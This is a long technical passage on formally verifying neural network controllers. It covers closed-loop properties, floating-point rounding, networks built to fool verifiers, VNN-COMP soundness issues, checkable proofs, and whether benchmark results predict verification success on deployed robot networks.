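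1. Start from a crash, where the distance is 0. "Drive" would cause one from 2 metres or less, but the network never drives there. The only other way to crash is to brake at a distance of 1 metre and a speed of 2, because the robot still moves 1 metre.
2. To arrive at 1 metre with a speed of 2, the robot must have chosen "drive" at 3 metres. The network does choose "drive" there, so this path is possible.
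3. Before that, the robot was at 5 metres, then 7, and so on. It will therefore crash from any odd starting distance of 3 metres or more.

If the network also braked at 3 metres, the path would end at step 2, and the robot would be safe from every starting distance of at least 2 metres. Both networks satisfy the open-loop property "never drive if that would hit the wall within the next second", but only the network that brakes at 3 metres avoids the wall.

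Searching backwards from a collision skips the many encounters that never come near one. The states of two aircraft are continuous, so the search has to group them into small regions. Bak and Tran's grid rounds the inputs, which can change an advisory, so a collision found this way still needs to be replayed with the original inputs.

One of their counterexamples lists an encounter second by second. Over 11 seconds near the end, the distance between the aircraft shrinks from about 4,200 to 1,800 feet. If the listed values follow the usual order of the networks' inputs, the other aircraft is overtaking from behind on nearly the same heading. The networks advise a weak right turn for nine seconds and then a strong one.

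Every advisory in this stretch is a turn, so a property such as "advise a turn when another aircraft is near and approaching" would hold throughout. The standard properties that forbid "clear of conflict" at close range do not apply here, because they cover only an aircraft straight ahead.

Whether a turn is enough depends on when it begins. In the listed encounter, a weak turn changes the heading by 1.5° per second and a strong one by 3°. In ten seconds, an aircraft flying at 300 feet per second would move about 390 feet sideways with a weak turn and about 770 feet with a strong one. An engineer could write an open-loop property that requires the correct turn early enough, but would first need a closed-loop analysis to work out when a turn comes too late.

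The finding concerns an early prototype of the compressed networks and does not show that aircraft in service have the same fault.

### How rounding changes a network's output

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but robots compute with rounded ones. The common 32-bit floating-point format stores about seven significant digits. It can represent 16,777,216 exactly, but not 16,777,217, which the computer rounds back to 16,777,216. The order of addition therefore matters:

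- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

A neuron adds up many terms, and different processors may add them in different orders. ONNX, the file format that VNN-COMP uses, does not specify the order, so the same file can give different results on two machines.

Rounding can break a property even when the order is fixed. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1). Its output always increases with x in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The computer rounds the denominator up from 16.00000286 to 16.00000381, which lowers the result by more than the larger numerator raises it.

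If a neuron adds 64 numbers between −1 and 1, rounding changes the sum by at most about 0.0001. An error this small rarely affects what a robot does, but it can change the robot's action if two actions have almost equal scores or if later layers greatly amplify the error.

### Networks built to mislead a verifier

Someone can also amplify the error on purpose. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of a computer's arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

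The sum above shows how such a detector could work. Suppose its result is s and the network adds 100(1 − s) to a steering command. In exact arithmetic, s is 1 and the added term is 0, so a verifier can correctly prove that the exact network steers safely. On a robot that adds the numbers in the other order, s is 0 and the command is wrong by 100.

Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact output, from practical soundness, which concerns the output the deployed computer produces. They prove that interval analysis and its variants do not guarantee practical soundness, and argue that achieving it takes much more computation. One difficulty is that a computer can add ten numbers, two at a time, in about 34 million ways, and the order may vary from run to run.

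These attacks matter most to a company that receives a network from a supplier it does not fully trust. They show that a proof can fail on the deployed computer, but not how often this happens with networks that nobody has tampered with.

Manino and colleagues tested ordinary networks by translating two older VNN-COMP benchmarks into C, a programming language common on small robot computers. VNN-COMP tools had found counterexamples to 208 of the properties, and for 206 of these at least one counterexample still worked in the C code, so rounding changed the outcome in about 1% of cases. They had no equally simple test for the properties that verifiers had proved, so they had to trust those proofs.

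### Verifying the code itself

Another option is to verify the program that runs on the robot, including its rounding. Software verifiers do this for ordinary C programs. To test them on neural networks, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which contains 912 small programs with known answers. They gave each of eight verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program. The table shows averages over the eight verifiers.

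| Programs | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single network layers | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 16% | 14% |
| Networks with limited sensitivity to their inputs | 9.8% | 0% |
| Logic puzzles encoded as networks | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 6.6% | 0% |
| Hopfield networks (a type of error-correcting network) | 5.9% | 3.8% |
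| Controllers trained by reinforcement learning | 3% | 0% |
| Networks that predict how a system's state spreads out | 0% | 0% |

The tools solved fewer than 10% of the programs in every category of whole networks. The reinforcement learning category is the most relevant to robots, because it contains the CartPole, LunarLander and Dubins Rejoin controllers that VNN-COMP no longer uses. These controllers have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 programs in this category, and the other tools solved none.

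The averages understate what the best tool can do. CBMC gave correct answers for 371 of the 912 programs, but it also reported 121 violations that did not exist. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. PeSCo made the worst errors for safety, declaring ten faulty programs safe.

Many of the false alarms seem to come from functions such as the exponential, whose code the verifiers did not have. When Manino and colleagues supplied code for these functions, CBMC's wrong answers on the affected programs almost disappeared.

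The tools have not improved steadily. Between its 2025 and 2026 versions, ESBMC went from ten wrong answers to none, but the number of programs it solved fell from 231 to 114.

### Wrong answers from neural network verifiers

Neural network verifiers solve far more problems, but they can give wrong answers. In VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers rejected 94 answers from NeuralSAT and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. These counts may overstate the number of false proofs, because Ladner and colleagues include both missing counterexamples and wrong results.

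Of NeuralSAT's 94 rejected answers, 86 came from the text classification benchmark, where the best tools found 662 false properties. NeuralSAT had valid counterexamples for 573 of those properties. The rejected answers could be false proofs or correct reports of a violation with an unacceptable counterexample. The second seems more likely for most of them, because the same version of NeuralSAT had far fewer answers rejected a year earlier, under looser rules.

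The old rules allowed a small tolerance that could make a true property look false. For example, the network from the first section computes the absolute value of x, so it is true that its output is at most 1 for x in [−1, 1]. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.00005 counted as a valid input, and its output exceeds 1. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software.

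Using one fixed software version makes the results reproducible, but the reference output is still rounded. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that, for inputs very close to the limit, whether a counterexample is valid depends on the software.

NeuralSAT's remaining rejected answers and α,β-CROWN's only one came from SoundnessBench. Its networks contain hidden counterexamples, so a buggy verifier may report that a false property is proven. On its 60 instances, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39 and NeuralSAT 13. NeuralSAT had eight answers rejected and Vibecheck had none.

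The competition may miss errors even on this benchmark, because it penalises a false proof only if a tool finds the hidden counterexample. The organisers plan to explore using the known answers instead.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can remove much of this doubt by recording its reasoning so that a simpler program can check it. For example, take the same network and the property that its output y is at most 1.5. The proof assumes the opposite, y > 1.5, and splits the input at 0:

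- If x ≥ 0, the network computes y = x, so y − x must be 0. But y > 1.5 and x ≤ 1 imply y − x > 0.5, which is a contradiction.
- If x ≤ 0, the network computes y = −x, so y + x must be 0. But y > 1.5 and x ≥ −1 imply y + x > 0.5, again a contradiction.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions and doesn't depend on how the verifier found the split. In a larger network, each case comes with a list of multipliers that show how to combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

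These proofs can be very large because they include every case from the verifier's search. The verifier also stores many intermediate bounds that it never uses. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace which bounds each contradiction depends on and delete the rest. Their best method made proofs 37 to 82% smaller on average and cut the time to check them by 30 to 88%, while adding 7 to 20% to the verifier's running time.

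Isac and colleagues work with a verifier that solves linear programs, whereas the best tools in VNN-COMP use bound propagation on GPUs. The competition's organisers describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal. A checked proof protects against bugs in the verifier, but it still applies only to a network computed in exact arithmetic, so it would not stop the attacks by Szász and colleagues.

### What a proof about a model still rules out

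A proof rules out a whole class of failures, even if others remain. If a verified racing car has accurate lidar readings and moves as the model predicts, its network will not steer it into a wall from anywhere in the starting strip. Ten successful test runs cannot establish this. The proof also helps after a crash, because engineers can look for the cause among the assumptions. They still have to check that those assumptions hold for the real car.

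A proof can allow for modelling errors by including a disturbance, as Akinwande and colleagues do, but the disturbance has to be large enough to cover those errors. If an engineer compares the model with the real car for 1,000 control steps and never finds an error above 1 centimetre, larger errors could still occur in up to 0.3% of steps, at 95% confidence. If they occur independently, a seven-second run with 70 steps could have up to a 19% chance of containing one. A monitor can check the proof's assumptions while the robot runs, but the robot then needs a safe response when an assumption fails.

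The proof also needs a margin for rounding error. If rounding changes a command by at most 0.001, the verifier can prove the property for all commands within 0.001 of the exact one. Standard formulas bound the rounding error for any order of addition, though the bound may be too loose for deep networks. Calculating this bound would reveal the problem in the steering network with the hidden detector, whose rounding error can reach 100. The bound must be calculated for the robot's number format, which on some processors has only 16 or 8 bits.

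No margin makes up for a missing property. Engineers could have found the problem with ACAS Xu only by checking for collisions.

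## Do benchmark results predict results on deployed networks?

Benchmark results can help an engineer choose a strong verifier, but they are a poor basis for predicting whether it will succeed on a particular robot's network. The two 2026 competition reports and the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues do not test such predictions. The published results do allow a weaker test of whether results on some benchmarks would have predicted results on others, and in many cases they would not have.

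### What a prediction would require

Predicting results requires fitting a rule on one group of networks and testing it on another. For example, an engineer could record the size, number of inputs and solving time of 200 benchmark networks, then fit a formula that estimates the chance that a verifier finishes within an hour. The engineer would then test the formula on networks from deployed robots. If it gives 100 of those networks a 90% chance, the verifier should finish on about 90.

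The test networks have to come from different projects. All 186 ACAS Xu instances come from one project, so a rule fitted on 166 of them may predict the other 20 very well and still fail on a racing drone's network.

A prediction rule also has to do better than a simple guess. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the 2026 regular track, so always predicting success for this tool would have been right 94% of the time.

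Time limits make failures hard to interpret. If a verifier does not solve an ACAS Xu instance within 116 seconds, this shows only that it needs longer. An engineer with one important controller could let the verifier run overnight, which is about 250 times as long. The extra time may allow only about eight more levels of splitting, because each level can double the number of subproblems.

Ladner and colleagues cite research on ending branch-and-bound runs early and on choosing settings for α,β-CROWN automatically. A good forecast would help with both, but their report contains none for robot networks.

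### Does the number of parameters predict success?

The parameter count is often the only figure a company publishes about its network, so it would be useful if it predicted verification success. The table groups 22 benchmarks from the VNN-COMP regular track by the size of their largest network. It shows the share of instances that two tools solved in 2026, averaged over the benchmarks in each group, based on the results in Ladner and colleagues.

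| Largest network | Benchmarks | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 parameters | 6 | 94% | 70% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 5 | Over 99% | 87% |
| 1 to 10 million | 7 | 90% | 61% |
| Over 30 million | 4 | 99% | 89% |

Success does not fall steadily as the networks grow, and PyRAT did best on the group with the largest networks. The table leaves out the certified-training benchmark, for which the report lists no size, and Yolo, for which it seems to list another benchmark's figures. The report gives Yolo at most 308 inputs, but Yolo's images contain 3 × 52 × 52 = 8,112 values.

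Larger networks can still be harder to verify. The people who propose a benchmark also choose its input sets, and they usually want problems that are neither trivial nor too hard to solve. In the power grid benchmark, for example, the proposers adjusted the size of the input changes according to whether a simple search could find a counterexample. Large networks therefore tend to come with small input sets, such as a single changing pixel for VGGNet16, while the tiny cersyve networks have to satisfy their properties over a whole state space. On a robot, the sensors and surroundings determine the input set, so using a larger network does not make it smaller.

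The number of inputs predicts PyRAT's results slightly better. PyRAT solved an average of 58% on the eight benchmarks with more than 2,000 inputs and 85% on the 12 with fewer than 1,000. But there are large exceptions. PyRAT solved 98% of MetaRoom, which has 5,376 inputs, and 10% of LSNC-ReLU, which has six.

These comparisons are rough because one benchmark can contain networks of very different sizes. The networks in TLL Verify Bench range from 17,000 to 67 million parameters, but it counts here as a single large benchmark.

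### Two controllers with the same layers

The AINNCS navigation benchmark is a cleaner test because its designers built it to find out how training affects verification. Its two controllers perform the same task and have the same layers, with about 4,600 parameters each. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other with set-based training, which adjusts the weights to suit whole sets of states.

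Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA took 412 seconds to verify the controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained controller, a factor of 181. CROWN-Reach took 135 and 22 seconds, a factor of six. JuliaReach verified the set-trained controller in 7.6 seconds but could not verify the one with standard training.

A formula that uses only the architecture and the task must predict the same time for both controllers. For CORA, the prediction with the smallest relative error would be about 31 seconds, which is off by a factor of 13 for each controller.

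The 412-second case is the relevant comparison for a controller with standard training. The rest of AINNCS may make such controllers look easier to verify than they are. Sasaki and colleagues describe networks in six of the 12 benchmarks as imitations of another controller, and mention reinforcement learning only for navigation and spacecraft docking. No tool has solved the docking problem, and CORA took longer to verify the standard navigation controller than to complete any other proof. Racing drones such as Swift also learned by reinforcement learning. Networks trained this way may be harder to verify than imitations of simpler controllers, but two benchmarks are too few to tell.

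Even networks with the same architecture and similar training can take very different times to verify. Ladner and colleagues list running times for individual ACAS Xu instances, and the first 42 appear to check the same property, over the same input set, on 42 of the 45 networks. The verifier nnenum took between 1 and 78 seconds on these instances, while PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds, so the effect of the network also depends on the verifier.

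### Image classifiers built to be verifiable

Certified training prepares a network so that verifiers can later prove it resists small changes to its input. Networks trained this way can still take a long time to verify, as some of the image networks in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark do.

Konstantin Kaulen trained six such classifiers. For each combination of dataset and allowed pixel change, he trained one network of standard width and one with wider layers. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows how often the verifier reached that limit.

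| Images and allowed change per pixel | Standard width | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the networks checked against a change four times as large caused far fewer timeouts. These are different networks from those checked against the smaller change, and training for the larger change probably made them less sensitive to their input. For a fixed network, a larger input set can only make a proof harder. The networks trained for the larger change are also less accurate. The standard-width one classifies 57% of unchanged images correctly, compared with 84% for the one trained for the smaller change.

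Width also had no consistent effect. On CIFAR-10, wider layers more than doubled the number of timeouts for the smaller change but made no difference for the larger one. A rule that adds a fixed penalty for width would therefore be wrong for one of the two pairs. The rule would also have to account for training, which developers often do not describe in enough detail for deployed networks.

These failures are expensive. The 2,994 timeouts used about 35 days of computing time and produced no answers.

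### Two networks that compute the same function

ReluSplitter makes stable neurons unstable without changing a network's output, which shows that networks that behave identically can differ in how hard they are to verify. Its 120 instances include both original networks from four older benchmarks and altered versions. The altered versions get three times the time limit.

In 2026, 96 of the properties held and 24 were false. Seven tools found all 24 counterexamples, including SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal baseline. Proofs were much harder for most tools:

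| Tool | Properties proved (of 96) | Counterexamples found (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 96 | 24 |
| Vibecheck | 96 | 24 |
| ACT | 90 | 18 |
| NeuralSAT | 84 | 24 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 24 |
| Bright | 58 | 24 |
| NNV | 51 | 6 |
| SuperSimple | 28 | 24 |
| n2v | 9 | 24 |

This difference makes sense. A search for counterexamples runs the network on many inputs, and the altered network gives the same outputs as the original. A proof, however, relies on bounds for each neuron, which unstable neurons loosen. The published totals combine original and altered networks, so they do not show how much of the difficulty comes from the alteration.

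A verifier may prove within seconds that one robot is safe but run out of time on another, even if their networks compute the same function and the robots behave identically in every test. Predicting whether verification will finish therefore requires information about the weights, and test results or a description of the layers are not enough.

A prediction based on benchmark results should treat proofs and counterexamples separately. In the benchmark of small image classifiers proposed by CORA's developers, α,β-CROWN solved 152 of 180 instances, 25 with proofs and 127 with counterexamples. A team that expects its controller to be safe wants to know the chance of a proof, and a score made up mostly of counterexamples is little help in estimating it.

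### Do tool rankings carry over?

An engineer may not need a precise forecast if the verifier that does best on the benchmarks is also likely to do best on the robot. Comparing results on similar benchmarks can test whether rankings carry over. Nine tools solved at least 95% of the ACAS Xu instances in 2026. The Cersyve and LSNC-ReLU benchmarks also concern control and use smaller networks, so if success on ACAS Xu carried over, all nine tools should have done well on both.

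| Tool | ACAS Xu | cersyve | LSNC-ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Vibecheck | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PyRAT | 100% | 92% | 10% |
| CORA | 99% | 92% | – |
| NeuralSAT | 98% | 100% | – |
| nnenum | 98% | 25% | – |
| Bright | 96% | – | – |
| ACT | 96% | 75% | – |
| NNV | 95% | 42% | 11% |

A dash means Ladner and colleagues list no result, because the tool either did not enter or timed out on every instance. Cersyve has only 12 instances, so each counts for about 8 percentage points, but nnenum and NNV still scored more than 50 points lower on it than on ACAS Xu.

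The two strongest tools did repeat their success. α,β-CROWN had the best score or tied for it on 21 of the 24 regular-track benchmarks, so it is a sensible first choice for a new network, at least for an engineer who can configure it as well as its developers do. But even the best tool may not succeed on a new network. α,β-CROWN also came first on the traffic sign benchmark, where it did not prove a single property.

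In closed-loop verification, it is unclear even which tool to try first. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all use the same control model, in which each command is held until the next. On 11 problems with continuous motion, at least one of them proved the property for the full starting set. According to the times listed by Sasaki and colleagues, CROWN-Reach was fastest on five of these problems, JuliaReach on four and CORA on two.

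The ranking of tools by speed can reverse completely within one physical system. For the ReLU controller in TORA, the cart on a spring, CROWN-Reach took 2.9 seconds, CORA 9 and JuliaReach 66. For the sigmoid controller, JuliaReach took 0.15 seconds, CORA 4.7 and CROWN-Reach 7.1. The activation may not be the reason, because the properties verified and the time horizons also differ. In the navigation benchmark, where the two controllers differ only in their training, CROWN-Reach took a third as long as CORA on one and ten times as long on the other.

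### Results on reinforcement learning tasks

The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares verifiers on controllers trained by reinforcement learning for CartPole, LunarLander and Dubins Rejoin. Each property concerns a single decision under sensor noise. Many tools performed similarly on an ACAS Xu property, but their running times differed more on these controllers. Bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew, and the tools α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled well.

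Someone who had tested these verifiers only on ACAS Xu would have expected little difference between them. The survey presents this comparison as curves but does not list times, so readers cannot estimate precisely how far apart the tools were.

It does list times for a different kind of tool, which searches for all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. The next table compares three such tools. PREMAP uses bounds and made no errors in these tests, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe use random samples and had error rates of up to 0.5%. The first task, VCAS, is vertical collision avoidance between aircraft.

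| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 12.8 s | 0.65 s | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | 32.4 s | 2 s | 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | 85.4 s | 12.2 s | 59 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | 656 s | 260 s | 66 s |

PREMAP was slowest on all four tasks, so the broad order carried over, but the order of the two sampling tools changed between tasks. Compared with the other sampling tool, RF-ProVe took half as long on VCAS, almost five times as long on LunarLander, and a quarter as long on Dubins Rejoin.

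The tools covered similar shares of the unsafe inputs on the first three tasks. On Dubins Rejoin, RF-ProVe covered 90%, ε-ProVe 85% and PREMAP 79%, so RF-ProVe did not gain its speed there by covering less.

All the networks in the survey's experiments are fully connected and use ReLU, and the controllers choose from a short list of actions. The racing drones' controllers instead output continuous motor or rotation commands, so even these results come from networks somewhat different from those that robots run.

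### Networks changed to suit the verifiers

Some benchmark networks started as realistic designs that their proposers simplified because verifiers could not handle the originals. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the explanations in which the proposers say this.

NN4Sys includes networks that help a database find records. The original design arranges several networks in a tree, where the output of one determines which runs next. Many verifiers do not support this switching, so the proposers trained one larger network instead. A legged robot might also switch between networks, using one for flat ground and another for stairs, and a proof about a single merged network would not apply to that robot.

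For the Yolo benchmark, the proposers took an object detector and swapped in a much smaller network for the part that analyses the image. The simplified detector takes 8,112 inputs, about one eighteenth as many as Swift's gate detector.

The ViT benchmark contains two vision transformers, a type of network that compares parts of an image with each other. One has only two layers and the other three, and they classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They also use batch normalisation in place of layer normalisation. Both methods rescale the numbers inside the network, but layer normalisation calculates the scale from each input, which adds a nonlinear step. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed values, so a verifier can treat it as a linear layer.

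These changes let tools start working on new kinds of network. But a result on the simplified version can poorly predict the result on the original, because the proposers removed the parts that caused difficulty.

### Instances chosen for their difficulty

Proposers also choose which properties to include. For ViT, they removed images for which an extensive search found a counterexample and images that a simple form of bound propagation could verify. They kept 100 of the remaining images for each network. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200 properties in 2026, so the benchmark measures little beyond how well tools prove difficult properties.

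The filter also makes wrong proofs hard to detect. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 ViT properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have a much better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The organisers rejected ten of its answers on other benchmarks, but the results don't show which explanation is correct for ViT. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

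The Challenging Certified Training benchmark makes it possible to calculate how much selection changes the apparent success rate. α,β-CROWN settled 95% of all 60,000 properties within 1,000 seconds. From these, Kaulen chose 60 instances, deliberately including many difficult ones. For each of the six networks he took:

- two that had needed up to 10 seconds
- two that had needed 10 to 100 seconds
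- three that had needed 100 to 1,000 seconds
- three that had timed out

Timeouts made up 5% of all the properties but 30% of the benchmark. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances, or 63%. That rate would be far too low as a prediction of its success on the next image for one of these networks. The success rate on a benchmark of tiny camera movements, such as MetaRoom, can be too high as a prediction for normal driving.

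### How teams choose benchmarks and settings

Teams vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking, and they can choose which ones to enter. They have a reason to vote for problems that their tool can handle, but they do not always do so. For example, they voted for LSNC-ReLU, on which most tools proved nothing. Five of the six benchmarks in the 2026 extended track concern cars or aircraft, and none of them affects the main ranking.

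A paper about a verifier can leave out benchmarks that its tool doesn't support, which could raise the reported success rate considerably. In the competition, Bright, a new tool for ReLU networks, solved 85% of the instances in the 11 benchmarks it entered (2,048 of 2,408), but 61% of the whole regular track. The 85% figure is correct, but it leaves out benchmarks that an engineer with a different type of network needs to know about.

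Reports also differ in what they count as a success. In the AINNCS results, CORA has a check mark for CartPole, with an asterisk because its proof covers a smaller starting set than the problem specifies. JuliaReach also proved the quadrotor and docking properties for smaller starting sets, but has question marks for both. Someone counting check marks would mistake CORA's partial proof for a full one and leave out JuliaReach's partial proofs.

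Developers also adjust their tools to each benchmark. CORA's team fine-tuned its settings for all the AINNCS problems. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranged from one billionth on the pendulums to 0.5 on spacecraft docking, and its team chose a different way to divide the starting set for several problems. The reported times do not include the time spent finding these settings. An engineer with a new robot would have to search for settings without knowing whether any will work.

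VNN-COMP partly guards against teams tuning their tools to the test. Kaulen and colleagues explain that in 2025, teams had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. This prevents teams from tuning a tool to particular instances, but they can still tune it to networks they already know. AINNCS reuses the same public problems with the same starting sets, so teams can tune their tools to the exact problems in advance, and good results may not carry over to new ones.

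### What the competitions are for

Much of this criticism would be unfair as a judgment of the competitions against their own aims. VNN-COMP exists to compare verifiers, and a benchmark no longer helps with that if every tool solves every instance. On the malware classification benchmark, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, which left hardly any room for a better tool to show an advantage. Removing easy problems is therefore reasonable. The AINNCS organisers want to show the range of existing methods and do not rank the tools.

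The competitions have also encouraged improvements. Kaulen and colleagues include the α,β-CROWN team's description of a new method that rules out parts of a problem early. The team says it can cut both problem size and total running time by more than half when verifying Lyapunov functions. Shared formats make it much easier to try several verifiers on the same network, and all the regular-track benchmarks in 2026 were available in the more expressive VNN-LIB 2.0 format.

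Collins Aerospace also contributed an industrial benchmark, with three networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. They have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, about the size of the Go1 walking controller. Seven tools solved all 62 instances. But the robustness properties allow only two to 16 of the 400 to 800 inputs to change, and the networks do not control anything. The result is encouraging for similar monitoring networks, but it is much weaker evidence about a controller whose inputs all change as the robot moves.

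A benchmark needs difficult problems to separate the best tools, but predicting results on deployed networks requires typical problems, including easy ones. Building a second benchmark would probably be better than making the existing ones serve both purposes.

### A benchmark that could predict results

A predictive benchmark would need unmodified networks from working robots, along with their memory, the switching between networks and the code that scales sensor readings. The organisers should choose robots at random from a list, because companies asked to volunteer networks may submit the ones they expect to pass.

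Many companies would refuse to publish their weights. In 2026, the VNN-COMP organisers released their evaluation platform so that teams could run it on their own servers. A company could use a similar platform to test verifiers in-house and publish only the results and basic facts about the network. An independent auditor would have to confirm that the company tested the network its robots use.

The input sets should come from operating records. For a small wheeled robot, the sets might cover the distances and speeds recorded over several months, with the sensor's known error added. The organisers would have to fix these sets before anyone ran a verifier, or someone might shrink them until the proofs succeeded. They should also record which readings occur together, to exclude combinations the robot never meets.

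For closed-loop problems, the horizon should match the robot's mission. The fastest run of the MonoRace drone took about 8,300 control steps, compared with 50 in the AINNCS quadrotor benchmark. Extrapolating from shorter problems is unreliable. CORA verified 30 steps of attitude control in 5.2 seconds but took 227 seconds for the 500 steps of CartPole, which has fewer state variables. Scaling the attitude control time by the number of steps would have predicted 87 seconds. The 227 seconds also covered only a small part of the starting set, and CORA did not prove the property for the full set.

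A test that counts only complete missions might record only failures. Trying 10, 100 and 1,000 steps as well as the full mission, and recording the longest horizon the verifier can prove, would be more informative. The organisers could also record what share of the starting set the proof covers. They should allow hours for each problem and publish how long each success took, so that engineers can see whether a longer run is likely to help.

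Half of the robots could be public, along with all their results, so that researchers can develop forecasting rules. The other half would stay secret until developers submitted their verifiers with fixed settings. If a verifier needs different settings for each robot, it should have to find them itself within the time limit.

Before the final test, each team would submit a probability of success for every hidden problem. A standard way to score such forecasts is to take the squared difference between the probability and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the verifier succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. If 94% of the problems are solvable, someone who always forecasts 0.94 has an average cost of

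0.94 × 0.06² + 0.06 × 0.94² ≈ 0.056.

A rule that uses information about the networks is worthwhile only if its average cost is lower.

The number of unstable neurons is a promising candidate for such a rule, because a verifier can count them in a quick first pass over the actual weights and input set. Another is the gap between the first computed bound and the property's limit. Both measures would differ between the two versions of a network in ReluSplitter, even though both versions give the same outputs. These measures may still fail on long closed-loop problems, where the robot's motion adds much of the error.

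The organisers could include a larger share of difficult problems as long as they published how common such problems are. Suppose difficult problems make up 5% of all problems but 30% of the benchmark. A verifier that solves a third of the difficult problems and all the others would score 80% on the benchmark, but its expected success rate across all problems would be 0.95 + 0.05/3, or about 97%.

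The benchmark would also need enough different robots. If a verifier succeeded on all ten randomly chosen robots, its true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. If it succeeded on all 30 of 30, that lower limit would rise to 90%. Testing 1,000 properties on one robot would not raise the limit in the same way, because the results would all depend on the same weights.
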